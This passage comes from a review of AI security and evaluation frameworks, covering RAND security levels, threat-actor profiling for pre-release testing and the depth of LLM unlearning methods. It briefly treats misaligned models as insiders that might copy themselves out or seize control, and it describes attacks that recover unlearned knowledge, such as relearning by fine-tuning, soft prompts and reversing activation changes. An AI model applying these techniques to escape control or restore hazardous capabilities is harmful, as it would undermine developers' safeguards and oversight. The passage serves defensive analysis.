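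An insider can also work for a much stronger attacker. Candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own person hired by the target, scores 1 for the three lowest tiers, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Once hired, this person has an employee's access and can draw on a state's expertise. Bribery scores 4 for both OC3 and OC4, so an employee who copies the weights may be working for either. A developer who claims to withstand insiders should therefore say whether it means only people acting alone.

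Thiergart argues that developers should also treat their own AI systems as potential insider threats, because a misaligned model inside a data centre might try to copy itself out or take control of the machines. RAND's definitions provide no way to assign such a model a tier, because it has no headcount or budget.

### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

Insiders can also steal valuable knowledge without touching the weights. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents about chip design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems more capable or efficient. They keep the five tiers of attacker and add five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, alongside the levels for weights. An organisation can choose, for example, SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

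The list for insights has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including looking over somebody's shoulder at a screen, learning secrets from former employees, and getting current employees to reveal them in conversation. These matter more for insights than for weights because an important idea may be very short. Participants in the project's workshop observed that someone could have leaked the attention mechanism behind modern language models in a phone call or at a party.

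This weakens the link between an attacker's resources and what the attacker can steal. The experts thought several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. A thief needs only the right hardware to run stolen weights, but using a stolen insight such as a training recipe also requires data, engineers and a lot of computing power. An amateur who steals a recipe could still sell it to somebody who has all three, so the attacker who uses an insight may belong to a different tier from the one who stole it.

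The evidence is again expert judgement, this time from 20 people. They gave yes-or-no answers about feasibility, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. A middling score might therefore mean that the experts disagreed rather than that the chance of success is middling, so comparing these scores directly with those from 2024 is risky.

ISL1 and ISL2 mostly consist of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal information classification, an insider threat programme and network segmentation. The guiding principle is compartmentalisation, limiting how many people and machines hold a complete insight. At ISL4 and ISL5 this can require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures could slow research considerably, and some may be impossible without government help.

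RAND's summary calls the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". RAND estimates what an organisation would need to protect a particular insight from a particular class of adversary, and leaves the organisation to decide whether the insight is worth that protection. RAND said much the same in 2024 about its levels for weights. A developer who chooses SL3 can cite RAND for the measures, but needs a separate argument that OC3 is the right adversary to plan for.

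### Developers' levels and the EU's Code of Practice

In 2024, RAND observed that AI companies' voluntary safety policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later matched passages from leading companies' public documents to the measures in a draft of the EU's code. These passages show what companies have said they do or will do, which may differ from the security they have achieved.

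Thiergart said in May 2025 that no public source gave the levels companies had reached. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. This is one informed person's impression from well over a year ago. She helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with the drawbacks of limited connectivity and fixed software.

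Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors their security is meant to stop (Safety and Security chapter, Measure 6.1, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). The goal must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities.

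The Code does not set a RAND level. Non-state outsiders and insiders correspond roughly to OC3, so a developer aiming for SL3 would probably cover both. The Code requires defences against hostile states only if the developer expects such attackers, so the company largely decides whether to take on the most expensive defences. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining how their measures meet the goal and how far they follow relevant standards or guidance. The Code cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance.

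The more specific security measures include four requirements aimed at insiders, beginning with background checks on employees and contractors, according to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* from ASIS, an association of security professionals. A developer may replace many of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives, but must justify the change.

The security commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. By publishing a strong model, one company can therefore release other companies from this commitment for their weaker ones. Signing is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was scheduled to begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026.

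The Code is less exact about people who attack a model through its normal interface or by fine-tuning it. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer releases the model. It gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples but, unlike Measure 6.1, does not require the developer to specify who might carry them out.

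## Describing likely misusers before a model is released

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer will test its most advanced models for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them. The research non-profit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and companies had published twelve such policies by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang (2026) examined how precisely these policies describe the people who might misuse a model in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. He found most of the descriptions too vague to test against, and proposed a standard way of writing them.

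In this master's capstone from Tsinghua University, Zhang focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Developers cannot recall these models or repair their safeguards after release, so they have to think about misusers beforehand.

### Twelve developers' safety policies

Zhang took the twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026 and collected every phrase that describes an attacker in connection with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

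| Developer | Who might misuse a model for weapons | Who might misuse it for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | No description |
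| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing; an expert |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; a well-resourced group with high skill | Only a measure of difficulty: flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find |
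| Microsoft | Someone with a science or engineering education; someone with a relevant PhD | People with low or medium skill; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | No description | No description |

Magic's description of an undergraduate is the most precise of these. An evaluator could recruit computer science students, give them three months and $1 million of computing, and see what they can break. But Magic doesn't specify whether the student works alone or what other equipment the student has.

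Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all used "well-resourced" in their policies without giving an amount. RAND's three upper tiers of attacker, whose budgets run from $1 million to $1 billion, could all fit that description. Labels for skill are also inconsistent. Someone with a science degree has a "basic" background in Anthropic's policy but is "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published newer text since the survey. The phrase about expert-backed teams comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), where it illustrates who might develop novel weapons. Anthropic revised that threshold in May. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold concerns a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people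 with recent PhDs from leading universities. This description is much easier to test against, but it still has no time limit, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 was still the newest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026.

Zhang surveyed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It refers to "novice actors", "an expert" and "small organizations", again without budgets or time limits. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its descriptions may change again.

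The survey covers few of the companies for which Zhang thinks profiles matter most. He notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Minimax have mostly not published descriptions of likely attackers. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among six companies that had signed international safety commitments but had not yet published a policy.

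### Six attributes and the evidence for their tiers

Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes, five with five tiers and one with four. He drew them from RAND's attacker tiers, a second RAND report on testing AI agents in biology, an analysis of deterring weapons of mass destruction, and a model of the stages of a cyberattack. RAND's attacker tiers combine money, people, time and equipment in a single ranking, but Zhang lets each vary separately, since a small extremist cell, for example, could have little money but a lot of expertise and patience.

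| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs their own copy | Builds tools and automated workflows around a model | Alters the weights | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Has intuitive mastery |
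| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a cluster of two to four | About 4–12 people, informal leaders | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more people, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources that the attacker controls | Large, permanent facilities | (no fifth tier) |
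| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models. Zhang adapted its tiers from STIX, a cybersecurity standard, and compared them with courses on language models. The order of the tiers is debatable. People who fine-tune a model are in S4, above those who build complicated automated systems around one, yet the hosted fine-tuning attack by Pelrine and colleagues needed only a handful of examples. Someone could also download a copy that another person has already altered, and would need only the skill to run it.

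Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about biology, hacking or another relevant subject without help from AI. The tiers follow Dreyfus's (2004) account of how people progress from novice to expert, and Collins's (2010) work on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot easily put in writing. Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) identified a shortage of such know-how as a major obstacle for weapons programmes. The attribute is especially important because a model that could supply the know-how would remove that obstacle.

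Zhang bases the tiers of organisational capacity mainly on Kilberg (2012), who classified 254 cases from a database of terrorism between 1970 and 2007 by leadership, division of labour and central command. Kilberg's classification supports the middle three tiers. Zhang added C5, which has no counterpart in that classification, to cover larger institutions.

Operational infrastructure is what the attacker can already use, and financial capacity is what the attacker could buy. The main distinction within infrastructure is between resources an attacker owns and resources that somebody else could take away, and it comes from a method for analysing computer intrusions. Zhang gives no data on how many attackers fall in each tier.

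Zhang does have data on what attackers spent. Oftedal (2015) studied forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and nearly all of them cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is at the top, having spent about $69 million on its programme. Some of the other figures are Zhang's own estimates from material he found online, and he calls the top tier preliminary because so few cases exist.

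The evidence on time is weaker. Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse (2017) had usable dates for 272 of 1,360 American terrorism cases. Zhang divides these into quarters by planning time: up to 20 days, 21 to 95 days, 96 to 285 days, and 286 days or more. He also gives an interquartile range of 20 to 95 days, which does not fit these figures. At least a quarter of the cases belong in T5, and only about 5% took less than a day. Zhang still uses narrow categories for short planning times because AI might speed up planning.

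For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the security firm Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, but this depends on the defender's alertness as well as the intruder's patience. He acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

Zhang restricts the attributes to capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, so even a complete profile omits the attacker's goals, access to the model, and knowledge of how its safeguards work. The developer of a hosted model would have to add all three to the threat model, whereas full access can be assumed for an open-weight model because anyone can obtain it.

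Zhang also considers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company worried about leaks of medical records would have to adapt the attributes, for instance to record what the attacker already knows about the patient.

### STIX labels for threat actors

STIX, from the non-profit standards body OASIS, is a standard format in which governments and companies share information about cyberattacks. Zhang summarises the labels for attackers in *STIX v2.1*. Analysts can record one of twelve types, such as criminal, hacker or terrorist, and one of seven roles, such as director, sponsor or malware author. They can also choose from seven levels of sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic.

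*6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, in STIX 2.0, explains why sophistication is separate from resources. A highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, and one with minimal skill may have the resources of an organised crime ring. The same reasoning supports Zhang's decision to keep his attributes separate.

Analysts mostly use STIX to describe attackers whose activity somebody has already observed. Its labels work well for sorting reports, but an evaluator cannot derive a budget or a time limit from the word "advanced". Zhang's dollar amounts and durations are more useful for setting those.

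People may also use the same labels differently. OASIS later set up a committee to make information about attackers mean the same thing to everyone who exchanges it. According to the charter in *Threat Actor Context (TAC) Technical Committee*, one aim is to help people "have coherent conversations in the STIX language".

### A completed profile

Zhang's example for biological weapons is a radicalised graduate researcher, whom he classifies as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The last column below applies his general advice on evaluation design to this person.

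| Attribute | The researcher | Tier | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Has used little beyond consumer chatbots | S2, though the definition of S1 fits better | Allow prompting but no fine-tuning |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has graduate training in microbiology | P3 | Recruit trained biologists |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | C1 | Have each participant work alone |
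| Operational infrastructure | Can use a shared university laboratory | I2 | Assume ordinary university equipment |
| Financial capacity | Has very little money | F1 | Spend less than $1,000 per participant |
| Time horizon | Has pursued the plan for several months | T4 | Run repeated sessions over a long period |

Zhang concludes that a model would add little to what this person already knows but could help with planning and logistics. He would therefore test the model on planning tasks rather than quiz questions, and with people who have a PhD or are completing one rather than with second-year undergraduates.

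His other example is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They are better with AI than the researcher and have more to spend, but know little about their targets. He would test whether the model speeds up their research on a target over several connected sessions. "Moderately capable" could describe both the researcher and the criminals, but an evaluation designed for one would reveal little about the other.

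Zhang puts the researcher's technical skill in S2, which requires someone to run their own copy of a model, but the researcher knows only consumer chatbots and so belongs in S1. The difference matters for safeguards because an S2 attacker, unlike an S1 attacker, can avoid a host's filters by running an open-weight model at home. Zhang also puts the criminals in I3, which requires them to own their infrastructure, but they rent it.

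These may be slips, but if Zhang departs from his own definitions in both of his examples, other people probably will too. He assessed the taxonomy's quality himself, against a published checklist for building taxonomies, and did not test whether independent raters agree. It would take little effort to have several raters assign tiers to the same twenty descriptions, and Zhang could then rewrite the definitions on which they disagreed most. Raters seem likely to disagree where tiers overlap. For example, a group of four people fits the size range of both C1 and C2.

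### Fixing the attacker before the evaluation

In medicine and economics, researchers often register an analysis plan before they see their results, so that they cannot pick whichever outcome looks best. Zhang wants AI developers to likewise specify the attacker before they see their test results. Otherwise, a company that finds its model helps trained biologists but not novices could say afterwards that it had been worried only about novices.

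Under Zhang's proposal, developers would describe attackers by all six attributes in their safety policies. With each new model, they would report how the evaluations took account of each attribute. An outside auditor would check both documents, and a public registry would record each profile, with dangerous details removed, before anyone knew the results. The registry would also show which kinds of attacker nobody had tested. Zhang models the audits on ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management.

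The profile should then determine how the evaluators run the test, including how many attempts they allow. Zhang asks whether a developer should report pass@5 or pass@100, the chance that at least one of 5 or 100 attempts succeeds. As with repeated attempts to steal weights, small chances add up. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is about 10% and pass@100 is about 87%. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how persistent an attacker the evaluators assume.

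Money rarely limits the number of attempts. Zhang notes that in April 2026 Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $3 per million tokens of output. At that price, an attempt that produces 100,000 tokens costs 30 cents, so someone with $1,000 could pay for more than 3,000 attempts, though the cost of input would reduce that number somewhat. An evaluation that allows five attempts therefore represents an attacker who gives up very quickly, even if that attacker has little money.

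Many attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which one worked. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works, but a novice with a hundred different laboratory protocols may not know which is correct, and would have to spend time and materials to find out. For biology, pass@100 is therefore probably a better measure of the risk from a skilled attacker than from a novice, even if both have the same budget.

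The attacker's technical skill and infrastructure determine which tools the evaluators should provide. For someone in S1, Zhang suggests testing jailbreaks that use only prompts. For someone in S4, he would add fine-tuning, automated searches for better prompts, and software that lets the model carry out long tasks. He also wants evaluators to supply any steps that the attacker could complete unaided. If the model fails at something a trained biologist already knows how to do, the biologist could still do it, so the failure should not count as evidence that the model is safe.

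An attacker's time is harder to reproduce in a test. Zhang recommends letting participants get used to the software before the test begins, since a real attacker would have had weeks to learn it. Developers are unlikely to delay every release for a six-month trial, so most tests will understate what patient attackers could do. OpenAI already partly allows for this by treating a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, citing improvements in tools and prompting methods.

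Tests can also underestimate risk when they give a model a small computing budget. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated the risk.

### Whether anyone can predict the attacker

Nobody can reliably list future attackers, as Zhang's evidence illustrates. An evaluator who had looked only at the forty European plots would have planned for attackers with less than $50,000 and missed Aum Shinrikyo. The taxonomy allows 5^5 × 4 = 12,500 profiles, and a developer can test only a handful of them.

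Evaluators always assume an attacker, whether or not they say so. If they give undergraduates a chatbot and two hours, for example, they have assumed an impatient attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge. Zhang adds that two developers with different assumptions can mistakenly believe they are measuring the same risk. He asks developers to state their assumptions in terms that others can compare, but not to agree on a single attacker.

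OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines in their thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares a team that uses its model with one that has only the best models of 2023. The companies may have good reasons for choosing different years, since these thresholds concern different attackers. But someone who saw only the headline results would not know that the baselines differed.

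This reply is a convincing argument for writing the assumption down, but it does not help a developer choose the right attacker. A developer could still register a weak attacker and pass its own test. Zhang's public registry might discourage this, since outsiders could see which profiles the developer had avoided.

Testing only against the strongest attacker works reasonably well for safeguards, because a filter that stops an expert with ample time will usually stop a beginner too. It fails for uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chance of success over the other tools they have. An expert may gain almost nothing from a model that would let a beginner do something new. Google DeepMind, in a policy quoted by Zhang, identifies attackers with low to medium resources as the ones likely to gain the most help with weapons. A developer who tests only with experts could therefore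 find little uplift and release a model that helps thousands of less capable attackers.

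## A proposed table matching unlearning depth to the adversary

Zhang's profiles describe an attacker but leave the developer to work out which defence would stop that attacker. Shankar and colleagues try to work this out for unlearning in their June 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They define three depths of removal and three classes of adversary, then tabulate the minimum depth for each of five threats. They present the table as a sketch of a standard that the field still needs. They ran no experiments, so the table depends on their reading of other people's results.

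### Three depths, three adversaries and five threats

| Depth of removal | What happens to the knowledge | Adversary it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | The model stops expressing it under ordinary prompts, but it may remain in the weights | Black-box: an unsophisticated attacker who can only send queries |
| Representation-level attenuation | It is weaker inside the model, but an attacker may recover part of it | Grey-box: an attacker who also knows that the developer applied unlearning |
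| True forgetting | Neither the outputs nor the internals contain it, as if the model had trained without the forget set | White-box: an attacker with the weights, gradients and activations |

Attenuation makes an attack more expensive for the grey-box adversary without ruling it out, so the middle row promises less than the other two.

The contrast between copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge best shows how the table works. If the only threat is that users will get a hosted model to recite a book, the harm lies in the output. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression enough in that case, so ordinary gradient ascent (explained below) would suffice. For hazardous knowledge, they require true forgetting when adversaries may get hold of the model, because those adversaries could recover anything left in the weights.

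Personal data raises a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a person may invoke a right to have their record erased. Methods that only hide information cannot demonstrate that it has been removed from the weights, which Shankar and colleagues consider a serious weakness. By that reasoning, suppression is too shallow for an erasure request, even if no user ever extracts the record.

The last two rows cover hallucinated associations (false connections that a model states as fact) and backdoors. Shankar and colleagues argue that accidental contamination of the training data, errors in a data pipeline and deliberate poisoning all leave the same kind of trace in the weights, and so call for the same unlearning. Suppression under ordinary prompts is especially weak evidence against a backdoor, because those prompts do not contain the trigger.

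### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

To use the table, a deployer has to know how deep each method goes. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training in reverse by adjusting the model's parameters θ to increase its error on the forget set. This tends to damage the rest of the model too, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

θ_new = θ − η_r ∇L_r(θ) + η_f ∇L_f(θ)

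As before, L_r and L_f are the errors on the retain set and the forget set. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which an error rises fastest, and η_r and η_f set the size of each step. The second term improves the model on the retain set, and the third makes it worse on the forget set. With η_r at zero, the rule is plain gradient ascent.

The third term has no natural stopping point, because a model can always get worse. Shankar and colleagues cite a test in which plain gradient ascent drove a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to around 10^71.

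Even a well-tuned version does not retrace the path that training took. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show why this matters with two simple linear models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models end up with slightly different weights. If a developer then applies the same gradient ascent to both, their difference Δ after t steps is

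Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the step size and the forget set. Each step multiplies part of the difference by more than one. If the models' predictions differ by 0.1 to begin with and the gap widens by 10% a step, it reaches about 11.7 after fifty steps. Both models cannot then be close to the one that the developer would have got by retraining without the forget set. A method that looks only at the forget set has no way to tell which history it is dealing with.

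Language models are not linear, so Yu and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the safety dataset, which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. They then applied unlearning to that dataset. Recently learned material was usually the slowest to unlearn. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, gradient ascent cut the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last.

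This result covers gradient ascent and two related methods that use only the forget set. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that also use the retain set, such as gradient difference, and methods that prepare for deletion during training. The result is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the methods that need the least compute achieve true forgetting, but it does not show that true forgetting is impossible.

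### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, gives gradient ascent a brake. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating this shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are identical. With β = 1, once the unwanted answer has become ten times less likely the multiplier has fallen to about 0.18. NPO pushes less and less on answers it has already suppressed, and so it wrecks the model much more slowly.

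Its weakness is what Shankar and colleagues call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely, often paraphrases of the unwanted answer. A developer who checks only for the original wording could conclude that the model has unlearned a fact that it will still output in other words.

Shankar and colleagues classify gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as behavioural suppression, though they rate NPO as somewhat more robust. They place one newer variant, Forgetting-MarI, close to attenuation. It tries to remove only what the forget set adds beyond the retain set.

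### Influence-based updates

Influence-based methods start from a different question: how would the weights have changed if certain examples had been missing from training? A standard approximation is

θ_new ≈ θ + (1/|D_f|) · Σ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The sum runs over the |D_f| examples z in the forget set, and ℓ is the model's error on one example. The Hessian H describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. Multiplying the raw gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the weights would have moved.

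A language model has billions of parameters, so H is too large to write down. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a matrix G that can be approximated efficiently. For a small change δ in the weights, the model's outputs on the retain set change by roughly ½ δᵀGδ. Dividing by G therefore makes the update large in directions that hardly affect retained behaviour and small in directions that affect it a lot. This builds protection of the retain set into every step, whereas gradient difference has to estimate it from small samples. McKinney and colleagues report that the method suppressed the forget set while disturbing other outputs less than earlier methods did.

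Shankar and colleagues place this family at an intermediate depth because it targets the contribution of the data to the weights, but they add that the attenuation is often incomplete, since the mathematics assumes a much simpler error surface than a language model has. Even the intermediate grade seems generous, because a grade based on a method's aim may be higher than its results justify. McKinney and colleagues name output suppression as one of their two main objectives, offer no formal guarantee, and found that further fine-tuning still weakened the unlearning.

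### Editing facts, redirecting activations and intervening at run time

Model editing changes individual facts. ROME, one of the best-known methods, finds the layer where a fact most strongly affects the output and makes the smallest change to that layer's weights that replaces the answer. MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers and can make thousands of them. Shankar and colleagues classify both methods as suppression because a fact can leave traces in places that the edit does not touch. Other researchers have recovered edited-out facts from hidden states and by rephrasing questions.

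RMU, the method behind the biology scores in the first section, works on activations. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that organises unlearning methods by their purpose, describes how RMU trains some of the model's layers so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random direction. A second loss term keeps the activations for retained text close to their old values. The later layers then receive something like noise whenever a dangerous topic comes up, which explains why someone who can find and cancel this change in the activations can recover so much of the suppressed knowledge.

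Inference-time methods leave the original weights alone and intervene while the model is running. In-context unlearning puts deliberately mislabelled examples in the prompt to override what the model learned. Another approach trains a small assistant model that knows the forget set and little else, and subtracts its scores for each possible next word from the main model's:

score = score_main − α · score_assistant

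The subtraction most reduces the scores of words to which the assistant gives high probability, which are mostly the forbidden ones. On other subjects the assistant spreads its probability more evenly, so the subtraction changes little. The constant α sets the strength of the subtraction.

These methods take few resources to apply and are easy to undo, but some require the developer to keep the data it was supposed to delete. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the added components. Shankar and colleagues place these methods at suppression. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) limits their use to cases where the adversary can only query a hosted model and is "honest but curious", asking normal questions about the removed information without crafting jailbreaks or adapting to earlier answers.

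### No method that reliably forgets

| Method family | Depth, according to Shankar and colleagues | Purpose, according to Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and gradient difference | Suppression | Removal |
| NPO | Suppression | Removal |
| Influence-based updates | Partial attenuation | Removal |
| Model editing | Suppression | Removal, for methods that subtract a learned skill from the weights |
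| Inference-time methods | Suppression | Suppression |

Methods designed to remove knowledge mostly hide it instead. Ren and colleagues find neither a theoretical guarantee nor direct evidence that gradient ascent removes the influence of data from a language model. Shankar and colleagues similarly conclude that no existing method reliably achieves true forgetting. Training with differential privacy gives formal guarantees, but it has to happen before anyone asks for a deletion, and in their view it only approaches attenuation. They also point out that current benchmarks can reveal failed unlearning but cannot prove that unlearning has succeeded. A deployer who needed true forgetting would have no standard way to check whether a supplier had delivered it.

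*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a second on English alone. It then trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs matched almost perfectly. The first model still relearned Korean much faster than the model that had never seen any. So equivalent behaviour, the first half of the survey's definition of true forgetting, does not establish the second half, which concerns the model's internals.

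When Lee and colleagues instead trained a fresh model with random weights to imitate the English-only one, the new model relearned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. Teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning also produced students that were much more resistant to relearning, in some cases nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data. A variant that uses less compute partially scrambles the weights before the imitation begins. At its strongest setting, it matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. These tests used small models and artificial tasks, and on hazardous knowledge the method helped but was less completely successful. The results suggest that a developer willing to use most of the compute of a new training run may be able to achieve something close to true forgetting.

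### A grey-box adversary who needs more than knowledge

In the table, the middle adversary differs from the black-box adversary in knowledge, but Shankar and colleagues associate the middle adversary with attacks that also require a particular kind of access.

Relearning is one of these attacks. Hu and colleagues describe an adversary who must be able to fine-tune the unlearned model but needs neither the original model nor the full forget set. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* classifies its relearning attacker, who downloads the weights, as white-box. It treats knowledge of the model's architecture separately, since people can usually look that up online.

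A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In a soft-prompt attack, the attacker skips the text and searches directly for numbers that produce the desired answer. The attacker needs a copy of the model, because a typical hosted chatbot accepts only text. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) presents its attack as one on open-source models that exploits full access.

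The survey's grey-box class therefore includes two very different adversaries. One has read about the unlearning method but can only type into a chat window. The other can fine-tune the model but may not know that the developer unlearned anything. The second is much more dangerous to a method that only suppresses what the model learned, although a definition based on the adversary's knowledge would rank the first higher.

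A deployer can avoid this by recording access and knowledge separately. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), which is a different paper from the one about overuse of the word "unlearning", suggests four things to specify:

- what kinds of query the adversary may send;
- whether they can download or fine-tune the model;
- what the interface returns, and how many queries it allows;
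- whether they can compare the unlearned model with earlier versions.

It also observes that restricting access to weights is more realistic than restricting what people may ask. This is a reason not to assume "honest but curious" users when planning defences for any public chatbot, because the host cannot make its users honest.

### The same threat in two deployments

The table assigns an unlearning depth to each threat, but the threat alone does not determine how much an attacker can do. For hazardous knowledge, the table specifies true forgetting, which no method reliably provides. A deployer who took that row literally would have to conclude that unlearning is useless for hazardous knowledge in every deployment.

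Suppression has little value for a downloadable model, given the fine-tuning and activation attacks on RMU described in the first section. It has some value against a person with only a chat window, who cannot carry out either attack. The host can also add filters and change the model if somebody gets past the suppression.

A hosted fine-tuning service falls between the two. McKinney and colleagues found that the update computed for the original model often still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model, so a host could reapply it with little compute after each customer's job. This repairs the unlearning without making it deeper, and the host can no longer rely on it once the weights are public.

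Shankar and colleagues do consider access in their text. Their advice on copyrighted content applies to deployments that face only black-box extraction, and their advice on hazardous knowledge mentions possible access to the model. But a reader who looks up a threat in the table can easily miss these conditions. A separate column for each form of release would show them in the table itself.

### Hallucinations with nothing to forget

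Shankar and colleagues present unlearning as the field's response to harmful or incorrect associations in deployed models, and their table assigns hallucination a removal depth. But two of the cases they use to motivate the survey suggest that unlearning is often a poor fit for hallucination. In 2023 a court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed citations invented by a language model, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave about fares.

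An invented citation usually has no source document, so there is no forget set. True forgetting would make the model equivalent to one trained without the offending data, but if no data were responsible, the developer already has that model. Lowering the probability of one false citation also makes other outputs more likely, quite possibly including another false citation. These cases also have no attacker, so it makes little sense to grade the defence by the adversary it withstands.

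If the airline's chatbot had learned a mistaken policy from an actual document, a developer could put that document in a forget set. But unlearning would not supply the correct fare rule, which the customer needs. Model editing would replace the wrong answer with the right one, and letting the chatbot look up the current policy seems better still. A more useful table would keep backdoors and false statements that come from identifiable training data, and leave out other hallucinations.

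### Knowledge that the attacker brings along

The survey claims that true forgetting holds against every class of adversary. This is correct in the limited sense that nobody can recover knowledge a model no longer contains, but an attacker can also put knowledge in.

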